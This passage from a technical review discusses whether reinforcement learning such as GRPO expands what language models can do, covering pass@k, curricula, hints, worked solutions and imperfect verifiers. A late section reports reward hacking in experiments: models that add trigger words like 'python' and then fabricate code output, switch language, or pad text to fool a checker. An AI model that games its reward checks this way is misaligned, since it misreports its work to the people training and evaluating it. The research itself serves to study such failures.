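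This suggests that Yuan and colleagues succeeded partly because their training problems were already within the model's effective support. Before reinforcement learning, their Llama model solved about 5% of the three-function problems, and it could solve many of the pairs within a moderate number of attempts. Even at a 5% success rate, a group of 16 rollouts, the size they used, has a 56% chance of containing at least one success. The surprising result is how far the skill extended beyond the training problems. Qu's Qwen models had no such starting point, though differences in model size, task and length of training could also have contributed to the different outcomes.

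The two studies are compatible if we distinguish the problems rewarded in training from the problems the model can solve afterwards. The model must solve some of the training problems to learn from them, but it may then be able to combine skills in ways the base model almost never did. Examples that combine skills can help produce those first successes, as can curricula, hints and mid-training.

To test whether combining the steps is the obstacle, Qu proposes giving a model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If a short beginning raises the success rate sharply, the model can carry out the later steps but has trouble starting or staying on the right path. This method doesn't require a separate exercise for every step, which would be hard to write for ordinary mathematics.

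### Attempts and checks within one response

In mathematics, the skills that training combines may be general ones, such as trying an approach, checking the result and revising it. In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen a base model's existing abilities when the model learns to chain these skills within one long response. They think it mostly sharpens when responses are short, the training problems are narrow and the reward depends only on the final answer.

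Chaining helps when a model is better at checking answers than at finding them. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealized model that makes independent guesses and always recognizes a correct one. If every guess has the same 10% chance of being right, the model finds the answer 65% of the time with ten guesses (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% of the time with twenty.

The benefit depends heavily on how accurately the model checks its guesses. Suppose each guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the model always accepts a correct guess but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. If it stops at the first guess it accepts, it will be right at most 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69% of the time, however long it continues. If it accepts half of its wrong guesses, the limit falls to 18%, compared with 10% for a single guess.

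Setlur and colleagues compared two tasks with Llama-3.2-3B. In Countdown, where checking an equation is much easier than finding one, reinforcement learning produced longer responses with more attempts, and accuracy kept improving when the researchers allowed 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. In multiplication of large numbers, where the model rarely checked its work effectively, 16 times as many tokens improved accuracy by no more than 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's multiplication solutions, which included checks. After this, reinforcement learning lengthened its responses, and extra tokens helped. As with the string functions, a skill had to be present before reinforcement learning could combine it with others.

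When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, GRPO lowers the probability of the token that ended it, so the model becomes more likely to continue, perhaps with another check. If continuing leads to a correct answer, the next update reinforces the longer rollout. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from failed rollouts, both rollout length and the number of attempts in Countdown stopped growing.

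They also applied their full method to Qwen3-1.7B and tested the model on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The figures are percentages.

| Test and model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, starting model | 35.5 | 52.4 | 65.2 |
| AIME 2025, after training | 43.8 | 60.8 | 67.2 |
| HMMT 2025, starting model | 22.2 | 39.5 | 54.9 |
| HMMT 2025, after training | 24.7 | 44.1 | 56.1 |

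Setlur and colleagues take the higher pass@32 as a sign that training did more than sharpen. This evidence is weak. The lead on AIME shrinks from 8.3 points to 2.0, less than one problem in a set of thirty, and the comparison stops at 32 attempts. The results on Countdown and multiplication are more informative about the mechanism.

Chaining also complicates pass@k, which counts a whole response as one attempt. In the idealized model, a response containing ten guesses has the same chance of success as ten separate responses with one guess each. A trained model could therefore score much higher at every fixed k while finding no more correct answers per token. To rule this out, a comparison would have to give both models the same total number of tokens. The trained model would still have an advantage on that test if its later guesses used earlier failures, for example by ruling out an approach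 or correcting the one faulty step in a solution.

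## What can be done when the model never succeeds?

If every rollout on a prompt fails, an outcome reward gives GRPO no learning signal. Qu's two Qwen models were stuck like this until they had seen combined examples. To get a first success, a trainer has to add information, such as a finer score, an easier set of problems, a hint, an earlier training run or a worked solution. The source of that information matters for the dispute about new abilities, because a model that copies a worked solution hasn't found it through reward.

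### Partial credit

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a task that the starting model appeared to have no chance of solving. They based it on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory, and turned the game into a small programming language. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the robot's next path, and the other adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues compare the language to a Turing machine that can read only on the left side of its tape and write only on the right. In a family of problems called HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

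Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was below about one in 4,300, at 95% confidence. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test case. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of one in 4,300 would have produced a success about every six steps. The true rate was probably much lower.

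Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages. For the first 100 steps or so, the reward was the fraction of test cases a program passed. This reward soon levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. A program can earn partial credit without the right idea, since one that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct. The researchers therefore switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole test set.

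Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. They call it grokking, a term for small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to generalize. But a long plateau followed by a sudden rise can also come from steady amplification of a strategy the model already uses occasionally. In a simplified policy with one logit per strategy, training raises the logit of a rare strategy at a rate proportional to its probability p, and each small increase in the logit raises p by an amount that is also proportional to p. The growth rate of p is then proportional to p², so 1/p falls at a constant rate. If p starts at 0.1%, 1/p starts at 1,000. After 90% of the time it takes for the strategy to become common, 1/p has fallen to about 100 and p is still only about 1%, so most of the visible improvement happens in the last tenth.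 The model may therefore have found the strategy hundreds of steps before the jump, and finding out when would require the training logs.

The extra information in this experiment came from the test cases, since nobody showed the model a correct program. Sun and colleagues note that the solution's underlying logic resembles building finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have applied a familiar method in an unfamiliar language.

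Partial credit worked only on some problems. On PREPEND, a harder family, the share of passed tests rose modestly and then levelled off, while the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. The process reward in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem confirms every correct token, whereas a test suite may give higher scores to programs that are no closer to a correct solution.

Once the model has produced a few successes, a trainer can also reuse them. Sun and colleagues stored successful responses and added as many as three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then converged more slowly. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

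A separate experiment tested how far such learning generalizes. The model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons, and it trained on six basic families of 1,000 problems each. It could already solve some of these, so an all-or-nothing reward was enough, and its success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200. After training, it solved 70–85% of new problems of the same difficulty. The rate fell to 50–75% on easy variants, 15–50% on medium ones and below 10% on hard ones. The model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, compared with almost none before training.

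The model almost always failed on arrangements in which the ball repeats the same path forever. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a failure to discover a new kind of solution. However, an accurate simulator would follow such a path without needing to recognize that it repeats, so the failures could also reflect numerical errors or the unfamiliar set-up, which placed one rotating polygon inside another.

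### Practice on nearby problems

A trainer can change the problems instead of the reward. Sun and colleagues trained the Manufactoria model on three basic families of problems, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. One intermediate family required programs that recognize colour patterns, and the other required programs that read the colours as binary digits and compare numbers. The two were about equally difficult. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practice on patterns, but its success rate stayed low after practice on numbers. General practice with the language was therefore not enough, and the intermediate problems had to share a method with the target. Choosing them required knowing how the target problems work, which a trainer may not know for a truly unsolved problem.

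Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with a few worked solutions from a teacher model. Each round has three stages:

1. The trainer samples the model up to 256 times on every training problem, repeats this with three random seeds, and records when the first correct answer appears. Problems first solved between attempts 33 and 256 form the "Frontier" group, and problems with no success form the "Beyond" group.
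2. The teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups, mostly those closest to the boundary of what the model can solve. The model trains on the solutions as ordinary text.
3. GRPO continues on a range of difficulties that includes hard problems but leaves enough solvable ones to produce a learning signal.

The next round measures the updated model again, so the boundary moves as the model improves. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on each of five models and tested them on the 560 problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The pass@256 values in the table are averages over the three benchmarks. The last two columns count the problems that became solvable within 256 attempts and those that stopped being solvable within 256 attempts.

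| Model | pass@256, start | pass@256, GRPO alone | pass@256, curriculum | Gained by curriculum | Lost by curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 39 | 6 |

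On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed, and failed only 38 that the starting models had solved. Sampling noise can't explain a difference that large.

It is harder to tell what the models learned. Some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 with 256 attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 53.3%. A limit on response length or a problem with answer extraction could explain this. If so, part of the gain could come from learning from the teacher's solutions to finish a response and put the answer in the expected place. Some first-attempt scores are also inconsistent between the paper's tables. Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9%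 on MATH500 after the curriculum in one table and 46.1% in another.

Cai and colleagues did not test the effect of the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning afterward. Even twenty solutions may be enough to change a model's behavior. The experiment therefore shows that the combined procedure expands coverage, but not how much of the expansion came from reinforcement learning.

### Hints after failure

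A hint gives away less than a full solution and lets the model write the rest. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) first asked how much ordinary reinforcement learning contributes beyond sharpening. In research at Scale AI covering more than 500,000 problems in mathematics, science and code, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and sorted the test problems each model newly solved into two groups. They counted an improvement as self-distillation if the starting model had solved the problem at least once in 16 attempts, since training had then turned success within 16 attempts (pass@16) into success on a single attempt (pass@1), and as a capability gain if it had failed all 16 times.

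Every model gained some capabilities, but self-distillation accounted for most of the progress at every size. Each model learned to solve about a quarter of the problems it had initially failed on its first attempt. The smallest model had 3,195 such problems and the largest had 1,532, so the larger models had less room to improve on these benchmarks.

Even the smaller category probably includes a lot of sharpening. A problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts will often go unsolved in 16 attempts, so solving it after training would count as a capability gain. Nath and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the measure "effective" capability gain and describing a stricter version that keeps sampling until the pass@k curve flattens.

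The training method Guide gives the model a hint only if all of its unaided rollouts on a problem fail. The model then attempts the problem again with the hint in the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human reference solutions, with instructions to point to concepts and strategies without giving the calculations.

The model doesn't have the hint at test time, so training has to adjust for it. Suppose a decisive token has a probability of 80% when the prompt includes the hint and 4% when it doesn't. Guide calculates the update for the prompt without the hint and multiplies it by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.04/0.80 = 0.05. This is importance weighting, the standard correction for learning about one policy from another policy's samples. Training became unstable when Nath and colleagues calculated the denominator without the hint too. They also removed GRPO's usual limit on the ratio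 and added an adjustment that gives more weight to tokens with small ratios.

The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven mathematics benchmarks, without hints at test time.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the human solutions | 40.4 | 53.8 |
| GRPO | 49.3 | 67.1 |
| GRPO, discarding all-correct and all-wrong groups | 47.9 | 66.4 |
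| Hints on every problem | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Guide, hints only after complete failure | 51.0 | 70.2 |

Giving hints on every problem worked far worse than giving them only after failure, perhaps because the model got little practice starting solutions on its own. Guide's advantage over GRPO is modest. Its lead in the benchmark average is 1.7 points at pass@1 and 3.1 at pass@16, but that average gives the 30 problems of AIME 2025 as much weight as the much larger GSM8K. Counting every problem equally reduces the lead to 1.1 and 1.9 points. With a 32-billion-parameter model and longer responses, Guide's lead in the benchmark average was 3.4 points at pass@1 and 2.2 at pass@16.

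Nath and colleagues also prove that a small Guide update improves the policy more than a GRPO update if hinted rollouts have a positive advantage on average. For a problem that the model solves without help with probability p, the extra improvement is proportional to

p (1 − p)^k × (average advantage of the hinted rollouts),

where k is the number of unaided rollouts. With k = 16 and the same average advantage, the extra improvement is about 8,500 times smaller at p = one in a million than at p = 1%. It vanishes at p = 0. The theorem therefore promises least on the problems that most need a hint. The calculation treats each problem separately, though, so a hinted success could still teach the model something that it uses on other problems.

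### Earlier runs and worked solutions

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) describes ReLIFT, a method that shows the model full solutions instead of hints. During reinforcement learning, the trainer collects the questions that are hardest for the model and obtains worked solutions to them. When a buffer of these solutions is full, the trainer pauses reinforcement learning for a step of supervised fine-tuning on them, then resumes.

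Fine-tuning on worked solutions can teach the model a solution that it would practically never sample. Fine-tuning maximizes log π, whose slope with respect to the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the slope is almost exactly 1. Under an outcome reward, the model has to sample the token first, so the average slope is p(1 − p), about a million times smaller. Worked solutions can therefore get a model off the plateau that slows reinforcement learning when successes are rare. Cai and colleagues' few teacher solutions might have a large effect for the same reason.

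*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses help from an earlier training run of the same model. The method, EAPO, first trains a base model with DAPO, then starts again from the same base model and uses the trained model as a guide. The new policy writes 15 of the 16 rollouts in each group alone. In the other rollout, the trainer compares the two models' probabilities for each token. If the new policy's probability is more than about 1.65 times the guide's, the trainer discards the token and samples a replacement from the guide.

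The guide replaces fewer than 4% of the tokens in these rollouts, yet more than 70% of the rollouts end in a correct answer. Training uses only the correct rollouts and drops the guide after 60 steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EAPO averaged 43.3% at pass@1 and 62.4% at pass@16 over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.6% and 59.4% for DAPO. Replaying complete successful responses from the first run gave 42.1% and 60.9%. Correcting a few decisions in the policy's own response seems to work slightly better than inserting a whole response from another policy.

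EAPO needs no solutions from people or stronger models, because the guide learned only from the base model's own attempts and their rewards. For the same reason, the guide can offer little help on problems that the first run never learned to solve. The paper doesn't count newly solved problems, so its results show that the model learns better from a given training set, but not whether EAPO helps it solve problems it had never solved before. EAPO also requires two training runs, so a single DAPO run with the same total number of rollouts would be a fairer comparison.

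### Preparing the base model

All of these methods intervene during or between rounds of reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) examined what should happen beforehand. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The problems required two to ten operations. They counted a solution as correct only if its final answer and every intermediate step were right, which ruled out lucky answers.

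Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO to copies of the model, using 200,000 training samples from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the model had trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. They report gains of up to 42% in pass@128. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond the model's ability.

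Zhang and colleagues call the productive range of difficulty the "edge of competence". They recommend training on problems that the model fails at the first attempt but solves within k attempts, then measuring again as the model improves. This curriculum needs no solutions from a teacher. Rewards on barely solvable problems strengthen skills that harder problems also use, as happened with Yuan and colleagues' nested string functions. The experiment may also explain conflicting results elsewhere, since pre-training may already cover ordinary mathematics benchmarks, while synthetic tasks often go beyond it.

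The model also needs some familiarity with the subject matter. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pre-training data consisted of very simple, two-operation problems set in a second context. The two contexts differed in wording but shared the same underlying arithmetic. Reinforcement learning then used problems with two to 20 operations in both contexts. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model didn't learn to solve problems in that context. A share of 1% was enough for transfer even to problems with 20 operations. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens, so 1% was still about 100 million tokens.

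Mid-training can provide such preparation later, with less computation than another pre-training run. Zhang and colleagues continued next-token training on worked problems near the limit of what the model could solve, then started reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, this combination scored 10.8% higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. The worked solutions gave the model information it would otherwise have had to discover through many failed attempts.

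A model may also lack general habits that make learning possible. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four that predict whether a model improves through reinforcement learning:

- verification, which means checking a result
- backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that has failed
- subgoal setting, which means dividing a problem into smaller ones
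- backward chaining, which means working from the desired result towards the given facts

Models that initially lacked these behaviours improved substantially after a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of them, followed by reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the behaviours help cause the improvement, since adding them changed the outcome. They help because a model that checks its work and changes course makes several attempts within one rollout, which makes success more likely. The list isn't complete, and according to the paper, the useful behaviours are likely to differ between tasks.

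### Did the model discover the solution or receive it?

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that reinforcement learning discovered anything. One hint that Nath and colleagues reproduce is to substitute x for a²/4 in an algebra problem. If the model was missing that step, GPT-4o supplied the idea, and training only taught the model to use it without the hint.

In many cases, the hint tells the model which approach to use, but the model must still carry it out. Suppose a problem has 1,000 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and the model carries out that approach correctly in 10% of attempts. If it chooses an approach at random, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A hint that names the right approach, which takes about ten bits of information, raises this to one in ten. To measure the contributions of the hint and the model, a researcher can test the model with the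 hint before and after training. If its success rate with the hint rises from 10% to 80%, training has also improved how well it carries out the approach.

Each method calls for its own control experiment, because the information enters by a different route.

| Method | Source of the extra information | Comparison that would isolate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Test cases | The same partial scores, shuffled among the rollouts |
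| Curriculum of Cai and colleagues | A teacher's solutions and the order of the problems | The same solutions without GRPO, and solutions to problems the model can already solve |
| Guide | Human solutions, rewritten as hints | Equally long hints that belong to other problems |
| EAPO | Rewards from an earlier run | One longer run with the same total number of rollouts |
| ReLIFT | Worked solutions | The same solutions, all used before reinforcement learning |
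| Mid-training | Selected worked problems | The same amount of text without the skill in question |

Nath and colleagues' fine-tuning on human solutions comes close to such a control. The fine-tuned model had access to more information than Guide and did much worse, which suggests that information alone doesn't explain Guide's scores. But the fine-tuned model had no reinforcement learning, and even without hints, ordinary GRPO also did much better than fine-tuning. A closer comparison would give a model the human solutions first and then train it with GRPO.

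Demonstrations that end in wrong answers are another useful control. If they help as much as correct ones, the model has probably learned a habit, such as checking its work, rather than the solutions themselves. Researchers can also distinguish between these by testing the model on problems whose key idea appears in none of the hints or demonstrations. A model that solves such problems must have found the idea elsewhere. It may have come from pre-training, and only experiments with known training data, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, can rule that out.

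Partial credit gives the best chance of observing a discovery, because a test suite can specify what a program must do without showing how to do it. For example, someone can check that a list is in order without knowing an efficient way to sort it. In the Manufactoria experiment, the model received only scores and had to find the programs itself. Sun and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence of discovery than a study that supplies solutions, but 128 failures per problem don't establish how rare the first correct program was. Determining that would require far more samples from the starting model, together with the training logs.

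## How accurate must the reward be?

The calculations so far assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one. Real verifiers sometimes reject correct responses and accept wrong ones. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3, and a test suite may pass a program that fails on inputs the suite doesn't cover. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics training set in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. It also cites tests in which language models acting as judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

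Two rates describe a verifier's accuracy. The true-positive rate t is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and the false-positive rate f is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A perfect verifier has t = 1 and f = 0. The 38% figure is instead the share of rejections that are mistakes. If a checker accepts 50 of 100 responses, all correct, and 19 of the 50 it rejects are also correct, that share is 38%, while t is 50/69, or 72%.

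### Random errors

Suppose that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a response is correct, and otherwise occur at random. If r is the true reward, 1 or 0, the verifier gives a reward of 1 with probability t when r = 1 and with probability f when r = 0. The expected observed reward is therefore

f + (t − f) r.

Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction t of correct responses and a fraction f of wrong ones. The average update is then t − f times what a perfect verifier would give, because adding the constant f to every reward, like subtracting a baseline, doesn't change the average update. The average update keeps its direction when t exceeds f, vanishes when they are equal, and reverses when f is larger. If t is 80% and f is 10%, it is 70% as large as with a perfect verifier.

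The update also becomes noisier. If the trainer knows both rates, it can replace each observed reward by (observed reward − f) / (t − f), which equals the true reward on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the variance of this corrected reward. For a prompt with success rate p, it is

p(1 − p) + [p t(1 − t) + (1 − p) f(1 − f)] / (t − f)².

At p = 0.5, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the variance is 0.505 instead of 0.25, so the trainer needs about twice as many rollouts to estimate the average reward as precisely. With t = 0.55 and f = 0.45, it needs about a hundred times as many.

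Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO over a whole run. Their simplified model treats one prompt, to which the policy gives a wrong response with probability w. The rate at which w changes is proportional to

−(t − f) w²(1 − w)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Only t − f can change the sign. If it is positive, w eventually falls to zero, so noise affects the speed of learning but not where it ends. The delay is worst late in training. With t = 1, w eventually falls in proportion to 1/time², so reducing the remaining errors by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as long. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, w falls only in proportion to 1/time, and the same reduction takes a hundred times as long. Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs under artificial noise. Accuracy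 on held-out problems rose when t was above f and fell when it was below.

### Rare successes need a better verifier

A verifier that works well on easy problems can be almost useless on hard ones. Among the responses it rewards, the share that are correct is

t p / (t p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 1% of wrong ones. If the policy succeeds half the time, 99% of the rewarded responses are correct. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, those attempts produce about one correct response and ten false positives, so only 9% of the rewarded responses are correct. The table assumes t = 1.

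| Success rate p | Correct share of rewarded responses, f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | Largest f that keeps the share at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 0.011% |

False negatives do less damage here. A verifier with t = 0.5 and f = 0 halves the measured success rate, but every response it rewards is correct.

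In GRPO, a group of rollouts that are all incorrect should produce no update, but a false positive makes it produce a misleading one. At a success rate of one in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of f = 1%, a group of eight contains a false positive 7.7% of the time and a correct rollout 0.8% of the time. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, whether or not it is correct.

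Random mistakes cancel out over enough groups, but a run may end before they do. On problems that the policy solves once in a million attempts, the 128,000-group run described earlier would produce about one correct solution, along with about 10,000 false positives at f = 1% or 100 at f = 0.01%. Reinforcement learning has its best chance of adding something new on these problems, so a claim that it added a capability requires a far more accurate verifier than a claim that it sharpened existing ones.

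### What GRPO's normalization changes

Cai, Wang and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's mean reward preserves the average direction of the step and shrinks it only slightly, by a factor of 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, is more of a problem. Rad and colleagues show that, for large groups, the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is (t − f)/σ, where σ also depends on the noise.

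With t = 1 and f = 1%, this difference falls only from 2.00 to 1.98 on a prompt with a 50% success rate, but from 31.6 to 9.5 on a prompt with a success rate of one in 1,000. Noise therefore reduces the weight of hard prompts relative to easy ones. The average update for each prompt still points in the right direction, but the sum over all prompts may point in a different direction than it would without noise.

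Normalization can also cancel the correction for noise. The corrected reward is the observed reward shifted and rescaled, and GRPO's subtraction and division undo both changes. Cai, Wang and colleagues therefore put their corrected values into the update directly, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their proof does not cover two other parts of GRPO. Clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, can change the direction of the update. Noise also shrinks the reward's contribution but not the penalty for drifting from a reference model, so the policy stays closer to its starting point.

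### Experiments with injected noise

Experiments with random errors mostly agree with the theory. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lv and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped up to 40% of labels with little loss of performance. At 40%, if the flips affect correct and wrong responses equally, t is 0.6 and f is 0.4, so t is still above f.

Egashira and colleagues ran their own tests on sums of three to six decimal numbers, whose true answers they could always compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. When the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers at random, or rejected 50% of correct ones, accuracy rose more slowly but reached a similar level. They note that Cai, Wang and colleagues found a larger drop in performance from random noise, although a correction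 recovered it.

The results change when errors depend on the text of the response. Cai, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier formats, such as decimals or answers without the requested box. The same response to the same problem always received the same verdict. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

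| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| Noisy rewards | 17.6 | 35.4 |
| Noisy rewards, backward correction | 31.2 | 43.0 |
| Noisy rewards, forward correction | 31.9 | 43.6 |

Since t − f was 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for risky ones, the formula for random errors predicts improvement for both, but training made the model worse.

The backward correction is the rescaled reward described above. The forward correction requires only t. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted response by 1 − t and the gradient of each rejected response by −t. The average multiplier is then zero for correct responses, because t(1 − t) − (1 − t)t = 0, and −(t − f) for wrong ones, so training works by making wrong responses less likely.

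Both corrections assume constant error rates, but this experiment used rates that deliberately varied, so their success is surprising. The corrected versions also differed in skipping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may account for part of that success. A run with uncorrected rewards and no division would show how much it contributed.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error in the reward, but not a random one. Suppose that 20% of responses to a problem are correct, and that the verifier also accepts any response containing a certain word, which appears in 5% of responses, correct or not. Responses with the word are always rewarded, while those without it are rewarded 20% of the time. Training therefore makes the word more common, and the false-positive rate rises with it from 5% towards 100%. Eventually t and f are both close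 to one, the responses in nearly every group all get the same reward, and the reward no longer contains any information about correctness. A check of the verifier before training would have found a false-positive rate of only 5%, which looks harmless.

More training makes such errors worse because it changes the responses that the verifier scores. The danger is again greatest on hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and finds an exploit once in 1,000, training will reward the exploit ten times as often as a solution.

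Egashira and colleagues planted several systematic errors in their arithmetic verifier.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Delayed, then close to normal |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
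| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Systematic rejections mostly delayed learning, since a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo kept writing English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. If the verifier rejected every answer in a subject, however, changing style would not help, and the model could learn nothing in that subject.

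Systematically accepting wrong answers was more harmful. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stopped. The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the model added a polite opening to mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that was never run and then made up the output.

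To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues average the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. If 20% of all responses are correct but 60% of those with the trigger are, this conditional advantage is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4 = +1. If only 5% of those with the trigger are, it is −0.375. In tests with many three-token triggers, common triggers tended to cause collapse if this value was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared before the policy learned to use them.

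The verifier's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training ended. When the verifier accepted near misses only above the true answer, or only below it, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted both. Yet training ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate from the one-sided errors.

Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten overcame most of the plateau, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step. The model usually kept the exploit, learning to include the trigger and also solve the problem. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and produced no updates, so only the perfect verifier's steps changed the model. These errors were artificial and the task was simple. In a real domain, a trainer may have no perfect verifier.

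### Language models as verifiers

A language model used as a verifier can recognize correct answers in unexpected forms that a rule-based checker may miss, but it also makes errors that a policy can exploit. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Egashira and colleagues, found that language-model verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of mathematics answers but led to worse models after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a fixed set may not reveal the errors a policy learns to exploit, because the set contains no responses from a policy that has adapted to the verifier over thousands of steps.

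Cai, Wang and colleagues compared several reward sources. In the "appeals" runs, a small language model rechecked answers that the rules had rejected. Another version used these appeals only to estimate t, then applied the forward correction. The scores are average pass@1 on the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and correction |
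|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the judge worked less well than training with the rules for every model, and Llama scored lower than it had before training. Even using a judge only to review answers the rules had rejected lowered the average for three of the four models, perhaps because it accepted wrong answers as well as correct ones. A strict checker that rejects many correct answers can therefore be a better source of reward than a more tolerant one.

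### When a meaningless reward raises scores

If t equals f, the reward contains no information about correctness and the theory predicts no systematic progress. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under various rewards, including one assigned at random, and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues report these gains, in percentage points:

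| What training rewarded | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
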